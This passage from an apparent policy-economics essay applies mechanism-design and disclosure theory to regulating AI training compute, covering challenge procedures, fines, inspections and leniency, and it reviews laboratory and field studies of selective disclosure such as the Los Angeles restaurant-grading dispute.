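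Lower-bound evidence can still inform a regulator that does not use it to impose burdens. If the regulator treats a developer the same whatever it shows, a developer with a large run loses nothing by proving the run's full size, for example to a confidential statistical register. Under the theorem, a regulator can also offer rewards, such as subsidised computing for developers that prove they have done large runs.

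Lost records are harder to accommodate. A developer that stayed under the limit but lost all its logs has no evidence to show, and any other developer can choose to show none. If the regulator exempts the first developer, then by the theorem it must exempt everyone. Under a strict default, compliant developers that lost their logs bear duties the regulator never intended for them.

The risk of losing proof affects whether a developer complies in the first place. Bull and Watson discuss a party that may have failed to invest, invested and kept proof, or invested without keeping proof. In the case of a training run, suppose that staying under the limit costs a developer k, an exemption is worth b, and usable records survive with probability q. If the developer complies but has no proof, the regulator cannot treat it better than one that did not comply. Complying is therefore worthwhile only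 if q × b > k. When records survive 80% of the time, the exemption must be worth more than 1.25 times the cost of compliance.

### Random requests

A regulator may not have time to examine everything, and a developer may refuse to reveal all its secrets. Evidence is then no longer normal, and the regulator can gain by choosing at random which records to request.

Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with three types. One can show only document 1, another only document 2, and the third can show either but has time to present just one. The regulator wants to pay $1 to the third type and nothing to the others. No single document identifies the third type. But the regulator can ask the developer whether it has both documents and, if it says yes, toss a coin to choose which one to request. A developer that produces the requested document gets $1, and one that fails pays a fine of $10. The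 third type always succeeds. Either of the others would succeed half the time, for an average payoff of

½ × $1 − ½ × $10 = −$4.50,

so neither makes the claim. In this example, any fine above $1 would be enough. The regulator learns that the developer has both documents while seeing only one, which could suit a developer that wants to limit what it reveals. The developer must make its claim before it knows which document the regulator will request.

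Bull and Watson prove that this sequence of claim, request and proof is all a regulator needs, even without normality. Deneckere and Severinov add that if no treatment is harsh enough to serve as a punishment, the regulator can implement more rules by letting the parties reveal their evidence gradually.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check one fact and tries to make as few wrong decisions as possible. The only penalty for a false claim is rejection. In one example, there are three facts, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and the listener wants to accept if at least two are favourable. For a regulator, the facts could be whether each of three data centres kept to its declared use. The best rule without randomness is to accept if the developer can show that centre A or centre B complied. This is wrong in two of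 the eight equally likely cases, or 25%. The regulator does better by asking the developer to name two compliant centres and tossing a coin to decide which to check. A developer with only one compliant centre then gets through half the time, and the error rate falls to about 19%.

Randomness does not always help. In another of their examples, a speaker has two independent scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The listener wants to accept if the average is at least 50, but sees only one score. Accepting any score above 50 leads to the wrong decision 25% of the time, because the speaker shows the higher one, and checking a random score against the speaker's claim does no better. Requiring a score of at least 67 cuts the error rate to about 17%, and no mechanism can improve on that. A regulator that lets a developer choose which of two safety tests to show should therefore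 set a higher pass mark than it would for the average.

The regulator can also decide in advance which combinations of evidence count. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper, a speaker has five facts, each equally likely to be favourable or not, and can show two. The listener wants to accept if at least three are favourable. If the listener accepts any two favourable facts, it makes the wrong decision in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The listener can instead divide the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accept only two favourable facts from the same group. Any speaker with at least three favourable facts must have two in the same group, so the listener still accepts every speaker it should, and it is wrong in only four cases.

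### When commitment helps

We have assumed so far that the regulator follows its published procedure. Whether it needs to commit to that procedure in advance depends on whether it would want to depart from it after seeing the evidence.

Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example in which commitment makes an enormous difference. The developer is one of 1,000 types, numbered 1 to 1,000, and the regulator has to guess which. The regulator cares only about being exactly right, while the developer wants the guess to be as high as possible. Every type can prove its number except type 1,000, which cannot prove anything. Type 1,000 has a probability of 2/1001, and each of the others has a probability of 1/1001.

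Without commitment, the regulator's best guess after silence is 1,000, since that type is always silent and is twice as likely as any other. Every developer also wants a guess of 1,000, so none discloses, and the regulator is right with probability 2/1001. If the regulator instead commits to guessing 0 after silence, types 1 to 999 all prove their numbers, and it is right with probability 999/1001. Only type 1,000 then stays silent, so the regulator knows that its guess of 0 is wrong. If it were free to correct this guess, the other types would expect it to and would stop disclosing.

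The result changes if the regulator's loss is the square of its error. Guessing 0 for type 1,000 now produces a very large loss. As the regulator gradually raises its guess after silence, some low-numbered types stop disclosing, but the smaller error on type 1,000 more than compensates. The best guess is about 61.8, the average number when types 1 to 61 and type 1,000 are silent. A regulator without commitment would make the same guess, as in Dye's model of missing proof, so commitment adds nothing.

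Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, identifies concavity as the critical difference. If the regulator's payoff is a concave function of the developer's, neither commitment nor randomisation helps. Concavity here roughly means that the regulator never prefers a gamble between two treatments to a compromise between them. This holds for a regulator that minimises squared error, but not for one that cares only about being exactly right, because a compromise between a right guess and a wrong one is also wrong.

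Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, likewise find that commitment makes no difference when the developer always wants a higher reward and the evidence meets certain natural conditions. Their analysis relies on truth-leaning equilibria, in which the developer tells the truth when it has nothing to gain by doing otherwise and the regulator takes unexpected disclosures at face value (Jiang 2020). But Jiang, in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows that such an equilibrium may not exist when the regulator has only a limited number of actions, as it does when duties either apply or do not.

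Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper separately proves that, for yes-or-no decisions with finitely many types, the best rule needs no randomness in the final decision, and some equilibrium without commitment produces the same result. *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the finding on commitment to a party that must first run tests with uncertain results, which it can then withhold. This extension generally requires stronger assumptions about the regulator's preferences, but not when the regulator can only accept or reject.

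The cluster example shows why commitment is unnecessary here. As before, 70% of developers are under the limit. Suppose a share r of these have no usable records, the rest can prove that they qualify, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Under a strict default, the regulator wrongly imposes duties on a share 0.7r of all developers. If it exempted everyone, it would wrongly exempt the 30% that are over the limit. The strict default is therefore better if r is less than 3/7, or about 43%.

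After qualified developers have come forward, the silent group consists of 0.7r under the limit and 0.3 over it. With r at 20%, about 68% of silent developers are over the limit. The regulator still prefers to impose duties on this group if 0.7r is less than 0.3. This is the same condition as for announcing the strict default, so the regulator will want to apply any strict default that was worth announcing.

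These theorems establish only that a good equilibrium exists, so a public announcement is still useful. By promising publicly to apply duties to developers that stay silent, the regulator steers them away from the equilibrium in which nobody discloses anything.

### Keeping to a harsh response

A regulator with more than two options may be tempted to break its promise. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper gives an example with three possible actions, which fits a regulator that can clear a developer, impose safety conditions or ban it. Suppose that 40% of developers are harmless but can't prove anything. The other 60% need conditions, and can either prove this or stay silent. Every developer likes clearance best and a ban least. The regulator scores 1 for choosing correctly between clearance and conditions, −1 for choosing the wrong one of the two, and 0 for any ban.

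The regulator does best by committing to impose conditions on developers that come forward and ban those that stay silent, for an average score of 0.6. But if every developer that needs conditions comes forward, only harmless ones are silent, and the regulator would rather clear them. Developers that need conditions would then stay silent too, hoping to be cleared. Without commitment, the regulator can average at most 0.2, for instance by imposing conditions on everyone.

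The threat is therefore most believable when the regulator would consider its response to silence right for most silent developers anyway. In the cluster example, imposing the ordinary duties for runs above 10^26 operations passes this test as long as most small developers keep records. A ban on every developer with missing records might not pass, since the regulator would know that some of them had done nothing wrong.

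Glazer and Rubinstein suggest in their 2004 paper that commitment may come from outside the model, for example from a wish to protect a reputation. An AI regulator that deals repeatedly with the same few companies would have this reason to be firm, because if it made an exception for one company, the others would expect one too. A law that applied duties automatically unless the developer supplied proof would go further by removing the regulator's discretion, although legislators could still change the law.

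Promises of leniency need the same protection. A regulator might promise to impose no duties on a developer that proves the full size of a large run to a confidential register. Once the regulator knew the size, it would have a reason to break that promise, and a developer that foresaw this would submit proof of a smaller run or nothing at all.

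## Inspections, fines and other informed parties in theory

When a developer is the regulator's only source of information, the regulator must treat that developer at least as leniently as any other developer whose evidence the first could match. That limit loosens when someone else knows about the training run or when inspectors can collect evidence themselves.

### Two lawyers and a judge

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that a decision-maker needs surprisingly little proof if the people who know the facts have conflicting interests. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example based on this work. Lawyer 2's client harmed lawyer 1's client, and a judge must set the damages. Both lawyers know the true amount, but lawyer 1 wants a high figure and lawyer 2 a low one. Only lawyer 2 has evidence, and it is very weak. For each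 wrong figure, she has a document proving that the damages are not exactly that figure, and she can show only one document.

If lawyer 2 were the only speaker, the judge would learn almost nothing. With two, the judge can use this procedure:

1. Lawyer 1 names a figure.
2. Lawyer 2 hears it, shows one document and names her own figure.
3. The judge accepts lawyer 1's figure unless the document disproves it, and otherwise accepts lawyer 2's.

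Lawyer 1 now does best by naming the true amount. Lawyer 2 cannot disprove the truth, but she would disprove any exaggeration and then name a much lower amount.

In the cluster example, a rival could take lawyer 1's place and the developer lawyer 2's. If the developer used 0.8×10^26 operations and the rival claimed 1.6×10^26, the developer could disprove the claim by showing that it used at most 1.2×10^26. A rival that knew the true total would therefore claim 0.8×10^26. This result depends on the developer having upper-bound evidence, because proof that it used at least a certain amount cannot disprove an exaggeration.

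### Challenges and measurability

*Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) shows that fines make even lower-bound evidence enough. Suppose the developer used either 0.8×10^26 or 1.2×10^26 operations, and the regulator wants to impose duties only at the higher amount. If the developer is the regulator's only source, the regulator cannot do this, because only a developer that used the higher amount can prove its total.

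Now suppose a cloud provider also knows the total but has no evidence. An exemption from the duties is worth $100 million to the developer. Applied to this case, Ben-Porath and Lipman's procedure has three steps:

1. The developer claims a total of 0.8 or 1.2.
2. The provider accepts the claim or challenges it. If it accepts, the regulator applies the treatment that fits the claim.
3. After a challenge, the regulator still applies that treatment, but the developer may show proof of 1.2, and both parties face the payments below.

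| Developer's claim | What it shows after a challenge | Developer pays | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Proof of 1.2 | $110 million | receives $110 million |
| 0.8 | Nothing | $111 million | pays $110 million |
| 1.2 | Proof of 1.2 | $110 million | pays $110 million |
| 1.2 | Nothing | $111 million | receives $110 million |

By the third step, the developer owes $110 million whatever it does, so if it has proof that it used 1.2, it hands over the proof to avoid owing another $1 million. The provider foresees this, so it challenges false claims and leaves true ones alone. A developer that used 1.2 and claimed 0.8 would gain an exemption worth $100 million but pay $110 million, so it tells the truth and nobody pays anything. A fine that depends on the developer's own evidence normally gives it a reason to hide that evidence, but here nearly all of the fine is already due when the developer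 decides what to show.

The general condition is measurability. Let Mᵢ(s) be the evidence that party i could show in situation s. A decision rule f is measurable if

f(s) = f(s′) whenever Mᵢ(s) = Mᵢ(s′) for every party i.

Measurability is necessary because if the parties want the same things and can show the same things in two situations, every procedure will play out the same way in both. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that it is also sufficient if at least two parties know the facts, the regulator can impose fines, and there is a limit to how much any party could gain from a different decision. Their results hold even if the parties can forge evidence, as long as forgery costs something.

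These results are also stronger than the ones for a single developer, because every equilibrium of the procedure leads to the right decision. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) explains why this matters. A regulator could easily make honesty an equilibrium by fining everyone heavily whenever their reports disagree, but any lie they all told together would then be an equilibrium too.

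In the cluster example, lower-bound evidence allowed only five of the 16 possible decision rules when the developer was the sole source. With a second informed party and fines, it allows all 16, because a developer's evidence differs at each of the four totals. If nobody has evidence, the number of allowed rules stays at two, however much the second party knows.

Lost records also remain a problem. If gaps in a developer's records leave it with the same evidence as a developer that did a larger run, the regulator can treat the two differently only if the second party has different evidence about each. A cloud provider with its own usage logs is therefore more useful here than one that knows the truth but has no evidence of it.

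In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux (2011) derive a related condition, evidence-monotonicity, without assuming monetary payments. They find that the decision-maker needs some ability to reward people for evidence. If a developer already gets its favourite outcome under the regulator's current belief, it has no reason to correct that belief. They also find that any decision rule can be implemented if just one party slightly dislikes lying, provided there are at least three parties and, whatever the decision, at least two of them would prefer a different one.

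### Who could challenge a developer

These papers do not discuss training runs, and each of the obvious candidates for the second party has a weakness. A cloud provider can prove how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know what the chips computed, and it wants to keep the customer. A chip supplier can prove how many chips it delivered, which puts an upper bound on the work the cluster could have done but does not show how much of it was training.

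Employees who worked on the run know the most about it and may have access to the logs. But they depend on the developer for their pay, and could not afford $110 million for a mistaken challenge. Kartik and Tercieux's result is encouraging here because employees seem more likely than companies to have a small distaste for lying.

A rival has the interests most opposed to the developer's but usually knows the least. The challenge procedure also assumes that each party cares only about the regulator's decision and its own payments, which may not be true of a rival. By challenging an honest developer that used 0.8, a rival would lose $110 million and cost the developer $111 million, and some rivals might accept that loss to hurt the developer.

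### Evidence that exists only some of the time

Measurability assumes that the parties and the regulator know exactly what evidence exists in each situation, which makes missing evidence informative. In an example by Banerjee and colleagues, a government must decide on a building project that poses a low, medium or high threat to the environment. The true threat is medium, but an environmental group claims that it is high. No document can disprove the claim. But if the threat were high, both the group and the building firm could prove it, and neither can.

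This reasoning fails when parties have evidence only by chance. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, study a court that wants to award more for high damages than for medium damages. The plaintiff and the defendant both know the true level. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damages but is consistent with medium or high damages. She has it 60% of the time if damages are medium and 40% if they are high.

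These frequencies differ, so it might seem that the court could use them. But suppose damages are medium and the plaintiff claims that they are high. If she shows the document two times in three when she has it, she shows it with probability

0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4,

and shows nothing stronger than the usual inconclusive evidence with probability 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 = 0.6. These are exactly the frequencies the court would expect from an honest plaintiff with high damages. The defendant has no evidence, so his behaviour can match as well.

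Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. Their condition, No Perfect Deceptions, requires that f(s) = f(s′) whenever

- no evidence that could exist in situation s disproves s′, and
- by withholding evidence in s, every party can reproduce the frequencies expected in s′.

They prove that a decision rule is implementable if and only if it meets this condition. The plaintiff with medium damages can carry out a perfect deception by passing as one with high damages, so the court must give the same award for both. The reverse deception is impossible because withholding can make a document rarer but never more common. However, deception in one direction is enough to prevent the court from separating the two levels.

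A small change to the evidence solves the problem. Suppose the plaintiff has a 5% chance of holding a second document if damages are high, and no chance otherwise. A plaintiff with medium damages can then no longer match the expected frequencies. The defendant can use this to make a bet in which he pays $100 if the plaintiff produces the second document and receives $4 if she does not. If damages are high and she shows everything, he loses $1.20 on average. If they are medium, he always wins $4. The court can therefore infer the level of damages from whether he is willing to bet. Banerjee and Chen build such bets into their procedure.

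A regulator can use the same test to choose which records to request. Suppose incident reports exist for 60% of dangerous training runs and 20% of safe ones. Developers with dangerous runs can match the safe frequency by hiding two thirds of their reports. Clean test results alone may be no better. If 60% of safe runs and 20% of dangerous ones have them, developers of those dangerous runs can also collect any reward for showing clean results. But if the regulator asks for both kinds of record, neither type of run can be passed off as the other, because dangerous runs have too few clean results and safe runs have too few incident reports.

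Banerjee and Chen's result requires at least two parties who know the truth and a regulator that can fine or pay them, although no money changes hands in equilibrium. The parties' evidence must also be independent given the true situation, which would be doubtful if a developer and its cloud provider kept their logs on the same system. Banerjee and Chen's procedure establishes what is possible in principle, and they do not present it as practical.

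### Inspection without consent

Ben-Porath and Lipman observe that the developer's incentives no longer matter if a regulator knows where the evidence is and has the legal power to seize it. But a regulator often does not know whether a record exists. In that case, even a severe law only gives the developer a strong reason to produce it.

A regulator may also be able to discover the truth itself, at a cost. Economists have studied this since Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), which considers a firm that knows what its project earned and an investor who can find out only through an expensive audit. They agree in advance when an audit will take place and how much the firm will pay. Without an audit, the payment must be a fixed sum, because if it depended on reported earnings, the firm would always report whichever figure cost it least.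 The firm will ask for an audit only if its payment after the audit, plus the cost of the audit, is less than that sum. In the best contract of this kind, audits take place only when earnings are low, much as a company pays a fixed return on its bonds unless it goes bankrupt.

A regulator could copy this arrangement by applying standard duties to every developer and inspecting only those that ask for lighter duties. Townsend also shows that random audits can leave both sides better off than auditing by a fixed rule.

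Inspectors can save money by choosing carefully whom to check. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) models a giver with one prize and several candidates who all want it. Payments are impossible, but the giver can check a candidate's claimed value at a cost and learn the truth. Under the best method, the giver picks a favoured candidate and a threshold. If every other candidate claims a value below the threshold, the favoured candidate gets the prize unchecked. Otherwise, the giver checks the highest claim and awards that candidate the prize if the claim is true.

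Suppose two laboratories, A and B, want the same block of publicly funded computing. The public value of giving it to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.08. If A is favoured, the threshold v* is the value of B's claim at which checking becomes worthwhile:

(1 + v*²)/2 − 0.08 = ½, so v* = 0.4.

The left-hand side is the average of the higher value, less the cost of the check, and the right-hand side is A's average value. This method yields 0.608 on average, compared with 0.587 if the government always checks the higher claim and 0.5 if it never checks. Neither laboratory gains by exaggerating, because A receives the computing unchecked only when B's claim is low, whatever A claims, and B never receives it without a check.

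However, the government must commit to these checks. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that when everyone is honest, each check costs money and only confirms what the inspector already believed. An inspector who could skip the check would do so, and candidates who expected that would start to lie. But when a developer controls the evidence, commitment often adds nothing, because reading a document is free.

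Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and catching a violation is worth $20 million to the regulator. If the regulator hasn't committed to inspecting, it will do so only if it thinks at least 5% of developers are cheating. Some cheating must therefore continue, or inspections would stop. A law requiring a fixed number of inspections a year would avoid this problem, provided the legislature also funded them.

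### How large a fine must be

Let g be what a developer gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that the regulator detects the violation, and F the fine. If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, it expects to end up with g − pF. Breaking the rule does not pay if

F ≥ g/p.

If the gain is 1 and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine must be at least 10. If the regulator also takes back the gain, the minimum falls only to 9. If an exemption is worth $100 million to the developer and the chance of detection is 2%, the fine would have to be at least $5 billion.

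A fine can't exceed what the company is able to pay, and the law may set a lower maximum. If the largest possible fine is W and the developer's gain is g, the regulator must raise the chance of detection, p, to at least g/W. For example, if the maximum fine is five times the gain, p must be at least 20%. The developer can also lower p by deleting records or moving work to a data centre the regulator does not know about, so a fine calculated from past detection rates may be too small.

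Wrongful fines raise the minimum further. If the regulator fines compliant developers with probability e, obeying the rule has an expected cost of eF, and the condition becomes F ≥ g/(p − e). With p at 10% and e at 2%, the minimum fine rises from 10 to 12.5, and a compliant developer expects to lose 0.25. The regulator can reduce this loss by improving its evidence, but not by increasing the fine.

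Banerjee and Chen avoid the need for enormous fines in their setting. Even if evidence has only a 10% chance of exposing a lie, no penalty need be much larger than the most that anyone could gain from a different decision. Under their procedure, each party forecasts whether the next one will disprove the agreed story, and a forecast above zero triggers small rewards for showing more evidence. Once a party is showing everything, its neighbour does best to predict its evidence honestly, and any party whose own report disagrees with that prediction is fined. A disagreement between two reports is always detected, so the fine doesn't have to make up for a low chance of detection. The procedure again depends on a second party that knows the truth.

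When fines are capped and no such party exists, the regulator may have to accept some worse outcomes. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties*, study how to award a prize when the winner pays a limited penalty for a false claim. With many candidates, the best method is to draw the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it. Weaker candidates then gain less by lying, because they have some chance of winning if they are honest.

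### Leniency for self-reports

A developer that has broken a rule and stays silent expects to pay pF, the probability of being caught times the fine. If the regulator offers a lower fine, R, to developers that report themselves, they will do so when R is at most pF. If p is 10% and F is 10, R can be as high as 1. This 90% discount leaves deterrence unchanged because a violator already expected to lose 1, and the regulator learns about the violation without having to find it. Any larger discount would make it profitable to break the rule and then confess.

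Leniency cannot replace detection. If the regulator has no other way to discover violations, p is zero and no developer will report if reporting carries any fine. Developers also differ in how well they can hide violations. At R = 1, a developer with a 5% chance of detection expects to lose only 0.5 by staying silent, so the best-hidden violations are the least likely to be reported.

The low fine for confessing should be available only before an investigation starts. Suppose the 10% chance of detection consists of a 12.5% chance that an investigation begins and an 80% chance that it then succeeds. If a developer can still confess for a fine of 1 after an investigation begins, it will wait until then to confess. Its expected fine is then only 0.125, so a violation that brings a gain of 1 becomes very profitable.

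A self-report can be selective too. A developer that used 1.6×10^26 operations might admit to only 1.2×10^26 to get the lower fine. The regulator can discourage this by reducing the fine only for the operations the developer reports and keeping the full fine for the rest.

### Collusion

The challenge procedure assumes that the developer and the cloud provider act separately, and they could cheat it by colluding. Suppose a developer that used 1.2 claims 0.8 and the provider challenges as usual. The developer keeps an exemption worth $100 million and pays $110 million, all of which goes to the provider. If the provider secretly returns $60 million, each ends up $50 million better off than if the developer had been honest.

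Cutting the provider's reward to $5 million would prevent this, because the pair would then lose most of the fine. But the developer could then bribe the provider to stay silent for little more than $5 million. The regulator can block both schemes by setting the reward above the value of the exemption, and the fine above the reward and the exemption combined. With a reward of $110 million and a fine of $250 million, the pair would lose $40 million on a staged challenge. A bribe large enough to keep the provider silent would cost the developer more than the exemption is worth, and a provider that accepted a smaller one could keep the money and still challenge.

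This remedy requires the government to keep part of the fine. Banerjee and colleagues show that a private contract between two parties cannot work this way if they are free to renegotiate, because they would cancel the contract rather than let money leave the pair. A regulator's fine avoids this problem as long as the two parties cannot cancel it themselves.

Rewards are less effective when the informed party has a long business relationship with the developer. A cloud provider that expects $300 million in future profit from a developer will not give that up for a $110 million reward. The regulator could instead offer rewards to several people who each know about the run independently. If five employees could each claim $30 million, buying their silence would cost the developer $150 million, which is more than the exemption is worth.

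## Experiments and field studies on people and firms that can withhold

The theory of disclosure assumes that readers of evidence will suspect the worst about anything missing, and that the holder of the evidence will expect this. Economists have tested both assumptions in laboratories, mostly with students, and in markets for food, health care and investments. None of these studies concerns AI training, but they show how often people draw the conclusions that unraveling requires, and what happens when they don't.

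### Silence in the laboratory

Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, set up laboratory markets in which sellers knew more than buyers about an item's quality. A seller could reveal the quality or make buyers bid blind. Behaviour fit a model in which buyers assume the worst about items whose quality was withheld, but only after the market had unraveled step by step.

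*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a simpler game. A sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it or stays silent, and a receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more for a higher guess, and the receiver earns more for a closer one. Senders cannot lie, so in theory everyone with a number above 1 shows it, and receivers guess 1 after silence. In practice, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. They predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence.

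*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) repeated the game with 60 University of Maryland undergraduates, who played 50 rounds without learning the results. Another 60 students played a version in which the sender had two secret numbers and could show both, one or neither.

| Secret number | Shown when the sender had one number | Shown when the sender had two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% |
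| 3 | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 92% | 91% |
| 5 | 95% | 93% |
| All | 57% | 65% |

In the one-number game, these rates imply that the average withheld number was about 1.8. Receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if withholding were unrelated to the number. Senders therefore earned more by withholding low numbers. Under the game's payoff formula, a sender with a 2 earned about 17 units if the receiver guessed 2 and about 57 if the receiver guessed 3.

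Farina and Leccese expected the second number to make receivers more suspicious, since a blank is easy to notice next to a disclosed number. Senders expected this too and showed their 1s and 2s twice as often, but receivers did not become more skeptical. A regulator with a reputation for being more suspicious of silence than it really is might likewise get more disclosure, at least until companies discovered how it actually treats silence.

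When Jin and colleagues told players the result of each round, disclosure increased over time. According to Farina and Leccese's account of the experiment, it became almost complete when players also switched between the two roles. Farina and Leccese also cite Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020), which found that learning also increased disclosure among American streetcar companies in the 1890s.

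Naive receivers only partly explain why unraveling is incomplete. In an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), which Farina and Leccese also describe, a computer played the receiver and so could not be naive, yet unraveling was still incomplete. Some developers might therefore stay silent when disclosing would benefit them, even if the regulator drew the correct inference from silence.

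### Choosing what to show

In the one-number game, a sender can only reveal or hide a single number, but a developer with dozens of test results can choose to show the regulator only the best ones. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection with 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender sees its color and draws some lettered balls from it. In a red urn, 45% of the balls are marked A and 10% are marked D. In a yellow urn, these shares are reversed. The shares of B and C fall in between. The sender can show one ball or up to three, depending on the version, and the receiver then states the probability that the urn is red. Senders earn more when this probability is high, and receivers earn more when it is accurate. Everyone knows how many balls the sender drew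 and sees the full result after each round.

If the sender drew only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. But a sender who draws 50 balls from a yellow urn will get at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if all senders show their best ball, an A is almost no evidence that the urn is red. Receivers partly understood this. After seeing an A, their average estimate of the chance that the urn was red fell from 82% with one draw to 64% with 50. In the 50-draw version, their estimates were still about 10 percentage points too high on average, given what senders actually did.

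The last two columns of the table give the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate, where 0 means the receiver learned nothing and 1 means the estimate tracked the colour perfectly.

| Balls drawn | Most the sender could show | Share of that maximum shown | Correlation observed | Correlation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
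| 50 | 1 | 100% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Senders with 50 balls to choose from showed nearly as many as they were allowed to. A regulator that checked only for missing documents would have found little wrong with these submissions, although receivers learned very little from three balls out of 50. Raising the maximum that senders could show from one ball to three increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when they had drawn ten balls, but did not improve it when they had drawn 50.

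Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring a sender to submit a fixed number of items does little when the sender has many more to choose from. Even with one ball drawn, when the sender could manipulate the evidence only by hiding it, compulsory disclosure made little difference in their simulation. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.34 if receivers also became better at reading the evidence, and stayed at 0.32 if they didn't.

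The effect was small partly because, in every version, a minority of senders already showed good balls when the urn was red but withheld them when it was yellow, apparently to avoid misleading anyone. In the version with three balls out of 50, they made up 17% of senders and earned about a fifth less than those who always showed their best evidence. These students gave up only a few dollars, and a company whose exemption is worth millions may not show the same restraint.

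A company can also disclose everything in a form that is hard to understand. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required senders to report truthfully but let them decide how complicated to make the report. Senders made their reports needlessly complex more than half the time, and this usually benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes. The published version suggests that receivers either did not see why a sender would complicate a report or overestimated their ability to work through it. A regulator can limit this tactic by prescribing the format as well as the content.

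### Labels, report cards and advertisements

Field studies examine real firms instead of students, but the researcher can no longer see everything the firm knows. When disclosure becomes compulsory, however, researchers can see what firms withheld while it was voluntary. Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in the United States this way. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, low-fat dressings carried them and most high-fat dressings did not. Once all dressings had to carry labels, those with the most fat lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

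Jin (2005) found that American health plans were less likely to volunteer data on their quality in highly competitive markets. A plan may gain little from proving its quality if this only leads to closer competition with rivals that can prove the same.

Koehler and Mercer (2009), cited by Farina and colleagues, found that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds. An investor who sees only the advertisements could take a few lucky funds as evidence of a skilled company, much as a receiver could mistake the best of 50 balls for a typical one.

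Compulsory reporting can change the behaviour it measures. Farina and colleagues cite Dranove and others (2003), who found that hospitals and surgeons responded to report cards for heart surgery by avoiding high-risk patients, and that sicker patients did worse. If a regulator published AI developers' safety test results, developers might similarly avoid the projects most likely to score badly, whether or not those were the most dangerous.

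High-quality firms sometimes choose not to disclose. *Incomplete Disclosure* finds that under a voluntary system of restaurant grades, the better A-grade restaurants tended not to disclose, while weaker A-grade and stronger B-grade restaurants disclosed to stand out from the rest. The study attributes this to countersignalling, in which a restaurant shows confidence by not proving its quality. This can work when customers have other ways of recognising a good restaurant. A leading AI developer might try the same with a regulator, which is another reason to announce in advance that developers who stay silent will face full duties.

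### The Los Angeles restaurant dispute

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 1998, and they became a standard example of successful disclosure. In 2003, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and concluded that grading had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They also found that hygiene improved almost as much where posting the card was voluntary as where it was compulsory. This could be because customers were suspicious of restaurants that didn't post a card, or because restaurants expected posting to become compulsory soon.

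Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and found that the 20% reduction did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began, and illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998. When they applied the original test to other Southern California counties, they found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading. They also criticised the original study's statistical model and its omission of the most common foodborne pathogen after salmonella. They argued that a short study is likely to find effects that are not there, because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions.

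Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. The second comparison is more informative if a regional outbreak distorted the earlier figures. Better habits spreading from Los Angeles to its neighbours could produce the same pattern, so the data do not prove that grading failed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. The 20% figure is still too uncertain to support disclosure rules elsewhere.

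There is better evidence that customers respond to a grade when they see it at the right moment. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to earn a second. The restaurants had no say in whether their scores appeared, so this is evidence for clear presentation rather than voluntary disclosure.

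### What carries over to an AI regulator

An AI regulator has advantages over a student or a shopper because it can spend weeks on one submission, hire specialists and ask follow-up questions. It also deals repeatedly with the same few companies, whereas the students in these experiments met a new, anonymous partner each round. But repeated dealings teach the regulator how to interpret nondisclosure only if it later finds out what the company withheld. The students learned because the experimenter told them the truth. A regulator that exempts a developer may never find out how much training the developer did. Random audits of developers that disclosed little would provide some of this missing feedback.

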